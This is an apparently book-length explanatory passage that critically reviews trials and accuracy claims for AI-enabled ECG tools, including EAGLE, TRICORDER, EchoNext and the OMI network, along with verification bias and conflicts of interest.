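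The second objection is about evidence of benefit. The ST-elevation rule is crude, but the trials that established emergency treatment largely used it to select patients. Sending many more people to the laboratory at night is worthwhile only if they live longer or keep more heart muscle. DIFOCCULT-3, a Turkish trial with 6,007 patients, addresses this question. It assigned interventional cardiologists to either the OMI approach or the guidelines' approach, and patients received the care of whichever team was on duty. In a subgroup without diagnostic ST elevation, Aslanger and Aggul (2026), in *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm*, report that doctors using the OMI approach identified 63.7% of blocked arteries, while the guidelines' criteria for high-risk NSTEMI identified about 7%. Specificity fell from 96.4% to 79.9%, so the OMI approach also produced many more false alarms.

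Well over half of the patients in that subgroup had a blocked artery by the trial's definition, far more than the quarter to a third that earlier studies found in NSTEMI. The difference suggests a broad definition, an unusually sick group of patients, or both. Powerful Medical reports that the trial showed treatment up to five hours faster and better short-term outcomes, but the main outcome is death and readmission after one year. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*, a case report that describes the trial's design, gave 2026 as the expected date for those results.

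Commercial interests complicate the argument. Smith and Meyers, who helped to propose the OMI category, are shareholders in Powerful Medical, as Lindow and colleagues disclose. Both helped design the Swedish study, as did Robert Herman, the company's chief medical officer. The company ran the software without seeing the patients' classifications and took no part in deciding who had an OMI. These precautions reduce the risk of bias in the accuracy figures more than in the choice of category.

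In response to the missed blockages, the developers say that nobody should rely on one reading. The study of 224 high-risk patients, co-authored by Herman, concluded that doctors need repeated ECGs and clinical judgement because the first reading cannot rule out a blockage. Cooper and colleagues likewise call OMI a clinical diagnosis and advise against using the network as a stand-alone test. This fairly describes how a careful emergency doctor works, and it fits the evidence that the network is better at confirming a blockage than at excluding one.

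It also means that the published sensitivities describe a use the developers do not recommend, a single reading with nobody overruling it. How well doctors and the network perform together depends on how doctors respond to the output, especially to "Not OMI". The Czech trainees who read ECGs with deliberately wrong suggestions often accepted them, and a busy doctor may stop repeating the ECG after a negative result. DIFOCCULT-3 comes closest to testing the recommended use, because its doctors combined their own judgement, the network and bedside ultrasound. Because of that combination, the trial can't separate the network's effect from the effect of instructing doctors to look harder for a blocked artery.

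## Finding a weak heart muscle from the ECG: the EAGLE and TRICORDER trials

A skilled reader can often recognise a blocked coronary artery on an ECG, but clinicians normally order an echocardiogram to judge how strongly the heart pumps. This scan measures the ejection fraction, the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A healthy ventricle pumps out more than half. A value of 40% or less can go unnoticed for years before it leads to heart failure, in which the heart no longer keeps up with the body's needs. Drugs can slow this decline, so early detection is useful. But an echocardiogram costs about $1,800 in the United States and an ECG about $50, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). No guideline recommends scanning everyone.

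### Training on ultrasound results

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had an archive of patients who had undergone both an ECG and an echocardiogram. Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) used it in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* to train a network to detect weak pumping from the ECG. They searched 625,326 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, according to Mayo Clinic (2019), and trained the network on pairs from 44,959 patients. Each ECG was labelled by whether the echocardiogram showed an ejection fraction of 35% or below, so no cardiologist had to label the tracings. A drawback of this simple label is that a patient with an ejection fraction of 36% counts the same as one with 65%.

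Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) describe the network's design in *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*. The network is convolutional, like the Stanford rhythm classifier, but it takes in all twelve leads. It cuts the ten-second recording into nine two-second pieces that overlap by one second, each containing 12 × 1,000 numbers. Six layers process each lead separately, and a seventh combines the leads. Two more layers come before the output, which is a probability of weak pumping between 0 and 1. A value of 0.256 or more counts as positive.

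On 52,870 other Mayo patients, about 7.8% of whom had an ejection fraction of 35% or less, the network had an AUROC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. In every 1,000 of these patients, it would flag 67 of the 78 with an ejection fraction that low and 132 of the other 922, so about one in three flagged patients would have the condition.

Some of the false positives may have been early warnings. Among patients whose echocardiogram showed no weakness, those the network had flagged were about four times as likely as the others to develop it later. The network may detect disease before the heart's pumping weakens, or it may respond to other illnesses that make later weakness more likely.

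### Why a weak muscle changes the tracing

The Mayo researchers reasoned that heart muscle disease disturbs the muscle's structure and chemistry in ways that should alter the ECG. The physiology makes this plausible. Scar tissue can leave a Q wave or a smaller QRS complex. An impulse takes longer to cross a stretched, scarred ventricle, which widens the QRS complex. Strained cells also change their ion channels and recover more slowly, which alters the T wave and lengthens the QT interval.

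Doctors knew some of these signs before neural networks. Attia, Tseng and colleagues mention an older score, built from six ECG findings, that detected 44% of patients with weak pumping at a specificity of 95%. The network probably does better because it can add up many faint signs, none of which is convincing alone.

*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to identify the signs these networks use. Most methods point to the QRS complex and the T wave. One group extracted six recognisable criteria from its network, including low voltage, a long QTc and abnormal Q waves, and taught them to cardiologists, whose accuracy at spotting weak pumping rose from 62.9% to 73.9%. But maps that highlight parts of a tracing can look just as convincing for an untrained network,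 and nobody has shown directly that a given feature corresponds to scarring in the muscle.

### Accuracy outside the Mayo Clinic

The 2019 test patients came from the same institution as the training patients. To validate the network externally, Attia, Tseng and colleagues ran the finished version on 4,277 people aged 35 to 69 in two Russian cities. These people came from the general population, and only 26 (0.6%) had an ejection fraction of 35% or less.

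The AUROC fell to 0.82. At the original cut-off, the network found 7 of the 26 cases and raised 111 false alarms. At a much lower cut-off of 0.0163, it found 22 cases but flagged 1,543 people, more than a third of the group, and 99% of those flagged did not have a weak heart muscle. Neither cut-off would work well for screening the general public. These sensitivities are uncertain because there were only 26 cases.

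The ultrasound reference standard was also shaky, and a network trained on ultrasound learns its errors too. The Russian study calculated ejection fraction from the ultrasound images in two ways, and the results agreed so poorly that the researchers discarded one of them.

Newer networks do better in hospital populations. Bollmann and colleagues describe a 2026 test of an algorithm that US regulators had cleared as an aid to clinicians. In 13,960 patients at four American health systems, it had an AUROC of 0.919 for detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less, with a sensitivity of 84.5%. The researchers had collected 16,000 ECGs, but 2,040 did not meet the software's input requirements, and counting those patients lowers the sensitivity to 76.5%. Foundation models, which learn general features from very large ECG archives before training on ultrasound results, reach AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95.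 Independent checks remain rare, and when another group tried to test 51 published models for weak pumping, it could obtain only four.

### EAGLE: alerts in primary care

An accurate network may still not help patients, because clinicians might find the same people without it or ignore its result. From August 2019 to March 2020, the EAGLE trial tested whether a network helped patients at Mayo primary care practices in Minnesota and Wisconsin.

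The researchers randomly assigned 120 care teams, with 358 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, to receive the network's results or provide usual care. Randomising teams was sensible because a clinician who saw alerts for some patients might have become more watchful with the rest. Over eight months, 22,641 adults without known heart failure had an ECG under these teams' care. The network analysed every recording, but only clinicians in the alert group saw the results. According to Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool*, the message for a positive result was "to consider ordering an echocardiogram". Clinicians also received an email. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, reports that weekly reminders followed if they took no action.

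The main outcome, a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days, occurred in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the usual-care group. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports this as five extra diagnoses for every 1,000 patients screened. The difference was only just statistically significant. Sau and Ng give an odds ratio of 1.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.61, where 1 would mean no effect.

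The 50% limit is looser than the 35% used in training, so it includes people with only mild weakness. Thao and colleagues, who include members of the EAGLE team, report rates of 0.9% in the alert group and 0.6% in the usual-care group for an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

The alerts hardly changed the share of patients who had an echocardiogram, which was 19.2% in the alert group and 18.2% under usual care. The difference was among the 6% of patients whom the network flagged. Clinicians who saw the flag scanned 343 of 692 of these patients (49.6%), while clinicians who did not see it scanned 253 of 664 (38.1%). Among flagged patients, 19.5% received a new diagnosis in the alert group and 14.5% under usual care. Both groups therefore had about 38 or 39 diagnoses for every 100 flagged patients scanned. The alert got more flagged patients scanned but did not help clinicians choose between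 them, and the additional scans led to a diagnosis about as often as the others.

A negative result did not rule out weak pumping. The network had given a negative result to 24 of the 102 patients in the alert group whose echocardiogram showed an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

### Why half of the alerts led nowhere

Even with emails and reminders, clinicians ordered no echocardiogram for 349 of the 692 flagged patients in the alert group. If these patients had weak hearts as often as the scanned ones did, scanning them would have produced about 135 more diagnoses, roughly doubling the number among the group's flagged patients. The true number is probably lower, because clinicians had reasons for not ordering the scan for some of them.

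Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, interviewed 29 of the clinicians, from the five teams that had followed the advice most often and the five that had followed it least. Some of the reasons for not following it were medically sound. One flagged patient had end-stage liver failure, and a heart scan was not a priority. Others were already known to have heart disease, and one clinician who received several such alerts began to disregard them.

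The way the alerts arrived also discouraged clinicians from acting on them. The emails were separate from the patient's record and often came after the patient had left, so acting on one could mean an unplanned half-hour phone call. They went to the primary care clinician even when the emergency department had ordered the ECG, and clinicians were unsure whose job it was to respond. Several disliked telling a patient without symptoms that a computer suspected heart failure, especially when the follow-up scan might cost thousands of dollars and turn out normal. Teams that often acted on alerts and teams that rarely did raised much the same complaints, so the complaints alone do not explain the difference.

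The clinicians who followed the network's advice most often diagnosed low ejection fraction twice as often as those who followed it least. This comparison overstates the network's benefit a little, because clinicians who order more scans find more disease, whatever their reason for ordering them. The clinicians who followed the advice most often also tended to have less experience with complex patients.

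EAGLE did not measure whether earlier diagnosis prevented deaths or hospital stays. Thao and colleagues estimated the long-term effect with a simulation that took its treatment benefits from older drug trials. They calculated an average gain of 0.014 years of healthy life per person screened, or about five days, at an extra cost of $386. Most people gain nothing, though a few may gain a good deal. The program looks cost-effective at about $28,000 per year of healthy life, but that figure depends on the health benefit assumed in the simulation. Mayo holds a patent on the technology, and Mayo and some of the researchers may profit from selling it to others.

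### Hospital patients in Taipei

Hospital patients are more likely to have a weak heart than people visiting a family doctor, but they are also seen by more doctors. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested whether alerts could still help in this setting. They used their own network, not Mayo's, on 13,631 inpatients treated by non-cardiologists at a teaching hospital in Taipei. They randomized patients by medical record number to determine whose doctors would see an on-screen alert.

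| | EAGLE: alerts | EAGLE: usual care | Taipei: alerts | Taipei: usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,573 | 11,068 | 6,840 | 6,791 |
| New diagnosis of ejection fraction ≤50% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Had an echocardiogram | 19.2% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| Flagged by the network | 692 | 664 | 629 | 583 |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 50% | 38% | 37% | 43% |
| Flagged patients with a new diagnosis | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |

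The Taipei trial counted diagnoses within 30 days, so its percentages are not directly comparable with EAGLE's. Doctors given the AI's results found more weak hearts without ordering more scans. Among flagged patients, 79 of the 231 scans they ordered showed a weak heart (34%), compared with 50 of 248 under usual care (20%).

This result is harder to explain than EAGLE's. The alert was the same for every flagged patient, so doctors could not use it to choose which of two flagged patients to scan. Tsai and colleagues suggest that it made doctors look more carefully and consult cardiologists more often. Cardiologists saw 29.3% of flagged patients in the alert group and 23.5% in the other group. Consultations account for only part of the gain, since 10 of the 29 additional weak hearts were in patients who had not seen a cardiologist. The researchers also thought of the consultation analysis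 only after seeing the data, and they describe it as a source of hypotheses.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers changed the trial's design. They originally registered a plan to enrol 84,000 patients at several centres and count ejection fractions of 35% or less over 90 days. Instead, they used one hospital, raised the limit to 50% and shortened the period to 30 days. They updated the registry in October 2024, more than a year after enrolment ended. They disclose the changes and argue that the new limit suits inpatients better, but the gain came mainly from ejection fractions between 31% and 40%. Scans of flagged patients found 15 cases of severe weakness (30% or less) in the alert group and 17 in the other group, so counting only the weakest hearts might have shown no difference.

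As in EAGLE, doctors did not act on about half of the alerts, arranging neither a scan nor a cardiology consultation for 310 of the 629 flagged patients. The 30-day death rate was almost equal, at 4.3% with alerts and 4.5% without, though a month is too short for heart failure drugs to show much effect.

### TRICORDER: an ECG in the stethoscope

EAGLE relied on ECGs that doctors had already ordered, while TRICORDER added an ECG to the stethoscope that general practitioners already use. The TRICORDER device, made by the American company Eko Health, works as an ordinary stethoscope but also has electrodes and a microphone. The clinician holds it near the top of the breastbone for 15 seconds while it records heart sounds and a single ECG lead. Software then gives yes-or-no answers for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. Mayo had licensed its low-ejection-fraction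 algorithm to Eko for hand-held devices. One lead carries less information than twelve, and *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, a 2026 review, gives an AUROC of 0.85 for an AI stethoscope of this kind in 2,960 American adults.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) published the trial protocol in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. In the UK, 70% to 80% of new heart failure diagnoses come only after an emergency hospital admission, although most of these patients had seen a GP beforehand. The researchers hoped the stethoscope would raise the number of diagnoses by 22% and lead to more of them being made outside hospital. Clinicians received one training session and used the device at their own discretion. In the usual British pathway, patients with a positive result for weak pumping have a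 blood test for natriuretic peptide, a hormone that a strained heart releases, and then an echocardiogram if the level is high.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *The Lancet*. They had randomised 205 London practices with about 1.55 million registered patients, 96 practices to the stethoscope and 109 to usual care. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the stethoscope practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 2%, while the researchers had hoped for a 22% rise. The share of diagnoses made outside hospital did not change significantly either.

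Clinicians did not use the device much. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each in a year, which covers at most 1.8% of the registered patients. Each practice averaged about 11 examinations a month, and the researchers had planned to step in if use fell to five. Use also declined over the year. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an Imperial College London article, Medcalf quotes the researcher Mihir Kelshiker, who blames extra steps in the appointment and poor links with the electronic record.

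The trial received much more favourable coverage in August 2025, when the researchers presented a different comparison at a conference. They matched patients examined with the stethoscope to similar patients from the usual-care practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. The British press reported that the device doubled the detection of heart failure.

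This comparison is weaker because GPs, not chance, decided who was examined. Suppose two 75-year-old women have high blood pressure, and one comes in breathless with swollen ankles while the other comes in about her knee. The GP will listen to the first woman's heart, and she is much more likely to have heart failure whichever stethoscope the GP uses. Matching can balance age and recorded illnesses, but not symptoms that nobody recorded. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley, in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), points out that the matched controls needed only a face-to-face appointment, not an examination with any stethoscope. He adds that the researchers could link records for only about half of the examined patients. A reader's comment under his article quotes the paper as finding that examined patients were older and had higher rates of high blood pressure and kidney disease.

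Comparing the two results suggests that part of the twofold difference comes from whom the GPs chose to examine. The examined patients were at higher than average risk. If their risk was five times the average, they would account for about 8% of expected diagnoses, and multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 should have raised the total in the stethoscope practices by about 11%, which the randomised result excludes. If they had been at average risk, the total would have risen by only about 2.4%, which the trial could easily have missed. This calculation is rough, because patients examined late in the year had little time to receive a diagnosis.

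A Nigerian trial of an AI stethoscope suggests what the technology can do when people use it. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports that the device doubled the detection of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease compared with routine obstetric care. The researchers recorded every woman in the device group and gave each of them an echocardiogram, so non-use and ignored results could not reduce the effect, as they could in a busy London practice.

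### What follows a positive result

Suppose a 58-year-old man has an ECG before a knee operation, and the network flags him. His doctor first needs to order an echocardiogram, since most flagged patients do not have a weak heart. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that two-thirds of the patients whom the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it. If his scan is normal, the doctor has to decide whether to repeat it in a year or two, because the Mayo researchers found that such patients have a higher risk later. No trial has tested what to do with them.

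If the scan shows an ejection fraction of 33%, the doctor has to find out why. Narrowed coronary arteries, a leaking or narrowed valve, years of high blood pressure, heavy drinking, some cancer drugs, a persistently fast heart rhythm and inherited muscle disease can all weaken the ventricle. The scan itself may reveal a bad valve, but finding other causes requires an angiogram, a magnetic resonance scan, blood tests or a family history. The cause also affects what happens next. For example, a surgeon can replace a valve, a patient can stop drinking, and relatives of a patient with an inherited disease need tests too.

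Critics object that the network does not identify the cause of a weak heart muscle. It predicts the ejection fraction, which measures how well the heart pumps but does not explain why it pumps poorly. The network also gives no reason for its prediction that a doctor could check. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a 2026 review, considers this problem most serious for conditions that clinicians cannot read from the tracing. A cardiologist who doubts a label of atrial fibrillation can look for P waves, but a doctor who doubts a flag for weak pumping can only order a scan.

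In *Turning ECG Data into Actionable Insight with AI*, Awasthi (2026) describes the network's result as a starting point for deciding which test comes next, not as a way to find the cause. Awasthi is a vice president of Anumana, which sells the Mayo algorithm, but he gives a good example. A 35-year-old man without symptoms was evaluated after a relative died unexpectedly. Readers considered his ECG normal, but the network flagged him, and an echocardiogram showed an ejection fraction of 18%. His doctors then diagnosed familial dilated cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease that stretches and weakens the heart. Without the flag, they might not have ordered the echocardiogram that led to the diagnosis.

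Finding a weak heart muscle is also useful before the cause is known, because the first drugs are much the same for most causes and a doctor can start them while the search continues. In EAGLE, 95% of the patients with a new diagnosis received at least one heart failure drug, usually a beta-blocker or a drug that relaxes the blood vessels. The evidence for using the network to choose who gets a scan is good from EAGLE and weaker from Taipei. Because the network looks only for a weak heart muscle, a patient whom it clears may still have a diseased valve. This is one reason researchers have built networks such as EchoNext that look for several structural diseases at once.

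But a tool for choosing who gets a scan helps patients only if they have the scan and benefit from the treatment that follows. In both alert trials, about half of the flagged patients had no further tests, and neither trial was designed to show whether the alerts reduced hospital stays or deaths. A later American study of Anumana's version, at centres including Duke and the Mayo Clinic, might have added evidence from several health systems. BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, lists it as terminated in May 2025 with 11,610 people enrolled.

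## EchoNext and the claim of superhuman accuracy for structural heart disease

Structural heart disease is disease of the heart's muscle, valves or chambers, rather than its rhythm. Much of it goes unnoticed. Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, cite a study that found moderate or severe valve disease in 8.2% of Americans aged 65 to 85 screened in pharmacies, almost twice the earlier estimates. They also cite a trial in which treating a narrowed aortic valve before symptoms began reduced the combined number of deaths, strokes and unplanned hospital stays.

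Researchers at Columbia University and the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals built EchoNext to find patients with structural heart disease from an ECG. It produces one overall score, meant to help doctors decide whom to scan. It is best known for outperforming cardiologists in a head-to-head test.

### One score for eleven conditions

EchoNext is a convolutional network, like the Stanford rhythm classifier. Its inputs are the voltages of a ten-second, twelve-lead ECG and seven values that a clinic already has: the patient's age and sex, the atrial and ventricular rates, and three intervals from the tracing. Like the Mayo network, it was trained on pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms.

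Sources differ on the number of pairs. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* gives more than 700,000 pairs from 230,000 patients, collected over 14 years. Physics World gives more than 1.2 million ECGs from the same number of patients. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) gives more than a million pairs from eight hospitals. Because the first two sources give the same number of patients, the 1.2 million figure probably covers the whole collection and the 700,000 figure only the share used for training.

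The labels came from the echocardiogram reports and cover eleven conditions. Four are an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a left ventricular wall at least 1.3 cm thick, a weak right ventricle, and a moderate or large collection of fluid around the heart. Another is a narrowed aortic valve, and four more are moderate or severe leaks, one for each heart valve. The last two are measures of high pressure in the lung arteries. The network has an output for each condition and a twelfth, the composite, for the chance that the patient has at least one of them. The composite is the one the researchers tested against cardiologists.

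A valve makes no electrical signal, so the network can detect valve disease only through its effects on the heart muscle. A ventricle that has to push blood through a narrowed valve thickens, while one that receives leaked blood stretches. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* describes the resulting signs on the ECG as indirect and lists enlarged chambers, slow conduction and changes in the ST segment and T wave. Several diseases share these signs. *Comprehensive clinical application analysis of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms* tested a separate network for each valve disease and found correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 between the networks' scores, compared with 0.06 to 0.49 between the diseases themselves. The networks seem to have learned mostly to recognize a strained heart, and much less to identify which valve was responsible.

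A composite is a sensible choice because the next step after any flag is an echocardiogram, which checks for all eleven conditions. Pooling them also raises the positive predictive value, because more patients have at least one of the conditions than have any particular one. In the data that the Columbia researchers later released, 5.4% of patients had a narrowed aortic valve, but 43.3% had at least one of the eleven conditions. The drawback is that the composite treats very different problems as equal. A man whose heart wall has thickened to 1.3 cm after years of high blood pressure and a woman whose aortic valve is about to fail both count as positive cases.

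The definition of the composite also affects how accurate a network appears. Abbaoui and colleagues, who include some of EchoNext's developers, describe four networks of this kind.

| Network | What counts as structural heart disease | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | Ejection fraction ≤45%, wall ≥1.3 cm, moderate or severe valve disease, weak right ventricle, high lung pressure or fluid around the heart | 0.85 |
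| rECHOmmend | Ejection fraction ≤50%, wall between the ventricles >1.5 cm, or moderate to severe valve disease, within a year | 0.91 |
| PRESENT-SHD | Ejection fraction <40%, moderate or severe disease of the left-sided valves, or severe thickening | 0.89 |
| ADAPT-HEART (one lead) | Same as PRESENT-SHD | 0.88 |

EchoNext has the lowest AUROC but also the broadest definition of disease, which includes mild thickening that barely changes the ECG. A network that reads a single lead has a higher AUROC, apparently because it targets more severe disease. The patients also differed, so the table can't be used to rank the four networks.

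### Thirteen cardiologists and 150 ECGs

In the reader study, 13 cardiologists judged from 150 ECGs whether patients had structural heart disease. They saw the waveform, the standard measurements, and the patient's age and sex, the same information the network received. They had no patient histories and could not examine the patients. Each cardiologist then saw the same ECGs again with EchoNext's score, from 0 to 1, and a note on whether the score was consistent with structural heart disease, based on a cut-off of 0.6.

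| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext alone | 77.3% | 72.6% | 80.7% |
| Cardiologists alone | 64.0% | 61.1% | 66.1% |
| Cardiologists with EchoNext's score | 69.2% | 64.7% | 72.4% |

News coverage has misreported some of these figures. Thirteen cardiologists gave 3,200 readings of 150 ECGs, half with EchoNext's score and half without. Some evidently did not read the full set, since all 13 reading every ECG twice would have produced 3,900 readings. EchoNext was right in 77% of its answers and found about 73% of the patients with disease. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* instead describes a comparison on 3,200 ECGs in which EchoNext identified 77% of structural heart problems.

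The percentages correspond to 62 patients with structural heart disease and 88 without. EchoNext missed 17 of the 62 and raised false alarms for 17 of the 88. Answering "no disease" for all 150 ECGs would have been right 59% of the time, so the cardiologists' 64% is only slightly better by this measure. The network's 77% is clearly better, although with only 150 ECGs its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 70% to 84%.

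As with weak pumping, cardiologists do not normally judge from an ECG whether a patient has structural heart disease, and they get no feedback on such guesses, whereas the network was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The study also withheld the evidence cardiologists normally rely on, so it does not measure how often they miss structural disease in their own patients.

Seeing the network's score closed only about two-fifths of the accuracy gap between the cardiologists and the network. The study says this result deserves further exploration (quoted in AJMC, 2025). The cardiologists must often have overruled the score, and they were usually wrong when they did. They had only the ECG tracing to go on, which gave them little basis for overruling it. A doctor who knows that the patient had a normal echocardiogram last month has a very good reason to overrule the score, and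 the study cannot show how such a doctor would use it.

### Imperial College's superhuman network

Researchers at Imperial College London made the stronger claim in 2026, when they presented their own network at a cardiology congress in Munich. In the British Heart Foundation's *AI finds hidden heart disease in under two seconds*, Ahmed El-Medany, who led the analysis, calls the network "superhuman AI". The charity, which funded the work, reports how often the network agreed with echocardiograms but does not report any comparison with cardiologists.

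The researchers trained the network first on 10.6 million ECGs and the clinical reports describing them, then on 72,475 ECGs linked to scan results. They tested it on two groups of American patients.

| | 5,442 patients | 61,520 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping: sensitivity | 77% | 81% |
| Weak pumping: AUROC | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Aortic stenosis: sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Aortic stenosis: AUROC | 0.85 | 0.73 |

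The charity's headline figures are "up to" 81% for heart failure and "up to" 90% for valve disease, each taken from whichever group gave the better result. The charity doesn't report specificity. That omission matters most for aortic stenosis in the larger group, where a sensitivity of 80% with an AUROC of 0.73 implies many false alarms.

Two of these datasets are the same size as portions of EchoNext's public data, so the Imperial team almost certainly trained and first tested its network on that data. The Columbia researchers have published 100,000 of their ECGs with labels from echocardiograms. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate ECG networks, puts the training portion at 72,475 ECGs from 26,218 patients and the standard test portion at 5,442 ECGs. The Imperial network can therefore be roughly compared with EchoNext-Mini, a free baseline network that the Columbia researchers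 released with the data. On the same test portion, EchoNext-Mini has an AUROC of 0.85 for weak pumping and 0.86 for aortic stenosis. Ten million extra ECGs seem to have added very little on this test, although the two groups may have defined weak pumping slightly differently. Accuracy may be limited by how much information the tracing and the ultrasound labels contain.

"Superhuman" can mean that a machine does a human task better than people do, as a chess program does. The Stanford network came close to this in naming heart rhythms, which cardiologists do every day. The word can also mean that a machine does something people do not attempt. A troponin test is superhuman in this sense, since no doctor can tell how much heart muscle has died by examining a blood sample unaided. Doctors ask how often the test is wrong and what to do with the result, not whether it outperforms them. The same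 questions suit a network that estimates the outcome of an ultrasound scan.

The British Heart Foundation says the technology cannot diagnose or rule out heart failure or valve disease on its own, but that patients at high risk could move up the queue for a scan. The Imperial team is now testing it on ECGs from 590 NHS patients in London and Bristol. Fu Siong Ng, the senior investigator, is also chief medical officer of Cardiovolt.ai, which aims to bring the team's technology into hospitals, according to the British Heart Foundation's *Superhuman AI powered ECGs move a step closer to clinical use*.

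### The run on 85,000 patients

The Columbia researchers also ran EchoNext on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. It classified more than 7,500 of them, about 9%, as high risk. About half of these patients had an echocardiogram over the following year, and nearly three-quarters of those scans showed structural heart disease.

Doctors probably did not see EchoNext's results, though accounts of the deployment differ. NewYork-Presbyterian says that the investigators "prospectively deployed" the network. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* describes a silent deployment in 2023, in which the software scored the recordings but nobody acted on the scores. The article also reports that EchoNext could have flagged nearly 2,000 cases that were otherwise missed, which makes sense only if no flags went out. Both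 descriptions can be true if the software scored new ECGs as they arrived and the researchers did not share the scores.

EchoNext ran silently, so doctors ordered scans for their own reasons. The patients it had flagged turned out to have disease about twice as often as patients having a first scan generally do. The hospital says that diagnostic yield roughly doubled compared with standard referral patterns, but EchoNext did not improve the yield, because no one was scanned on its advice. The result is useful evidence that the score sorts patients well. It is not yet evidence that alerts would lead to more diagnoses, which EAGLE tested for weak pumping.

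It is also unknown how many of the roughly 3,750 patients who were flagged in the silent run but not scanned had structural heart disease. If three-quarters did, as among those who were scanned, doctors missed about 2,800 cases. The estimate of nearly 2,000 missed cases implies a rate of just over half. A lower rate is reasonable, since doctors scan the patients who worry them most, but the true rate could be lower still.

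This problem is called verification bias or referral bias, and it can distort every measure of accuracy. Suppose 10,000 people have an ECG and 1,000 of them have structural heart disease. A network flags 700 of the people with the disease and 900 of the 9,000 without it. Doctors cannot see the flags, but they also notice abnormal tracings, so they scan half of the flagged people and only a tenth of the rest.

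| | Everyone | People who had a scan |
|---|---|---|
| With disease, flagged | 700 | 350 |
| With disease, cleared | 300 | 30 |
| Without disease, flagged | 900 | 450 |
| Without disease, cleared | 8,100 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 92% |
| Specificity | 90% | 64% |

A researcher who has only the scans would think the network misses one case in twelve. It actually misses three in ten, but the other 270 missed patients have no scan. The network would also seem to raise false alarms far more often than it does, because most of the healthy people it cleared have no scan either.

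The positive predictive value is 44% in both columns of this example only because the doctors scanned flagged people with and without disease at the same rate. In practice, doctors scan breathless patients first. If 490 of the 800 flagged people they scanned had had disease, the positive predictive value would have appeared to be 61%. The three-quarters that NewYork-Presbyterian reports may be too high for the same reason.

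Accuracy figures from scanned patients also may not apply to everyone who has an ECG. EchoNext wrongly flagged 19% of patients without disease in the reader study, but it flagged only 9% of the whole group in the silent run. Either the researchers used a stricter cut-off in the silent run, or people whom no doctor has sent for a scan have more normal ECGs, or both.

The remedy is to scan people regardless of their doctors' opinions, ideally including some the network classified as low-risk. Medical Dialogues mentions a small prospective pilot in which 73% of high-risk participants had unrecognised structural heart disease. This is consistent with the silent run, though people who accept an invitation to a heart scan may be sicker than those who decline.

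### EchoNext-Mini in Boston

Otabor and colleagues, who did not help develop EchoNext, ran EchoNext-Mini on ECGs from 45,878 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They did not retrain it, so this was strict external validation. Every patient had an echocardiogram within a year after the ECG, and half had one within two days. The Boston patients were older than those in New York, and more of them were white (69% vs. 29%).

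The composite AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.790. This is a modest loss for a new city and a different ultrasound database, and it is within the range the developers had reported for the full EchoNext at outside hospitals. The AUROC for single conditions ranged from 0.837 for a weak right ventricle to 0.679 for a thick left ventricular wall, the most common of the eleven conditions. For aortic stenosis, the AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.783.

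The network did worse within each age group than it did overall, with an AUROC of 0.773 for patients under 65, 0.751 for those aged 65 to 79 and 0.732 for those aged 80 or over. The overall figure is higher because it also includes comparisons between patients in different age groups, where age alone sorts patients fairly well. Structural heart disease was present in 70% of the oldest group and 32% of the youngest. Doctors can use this difference without a network because they already know a patient's age.

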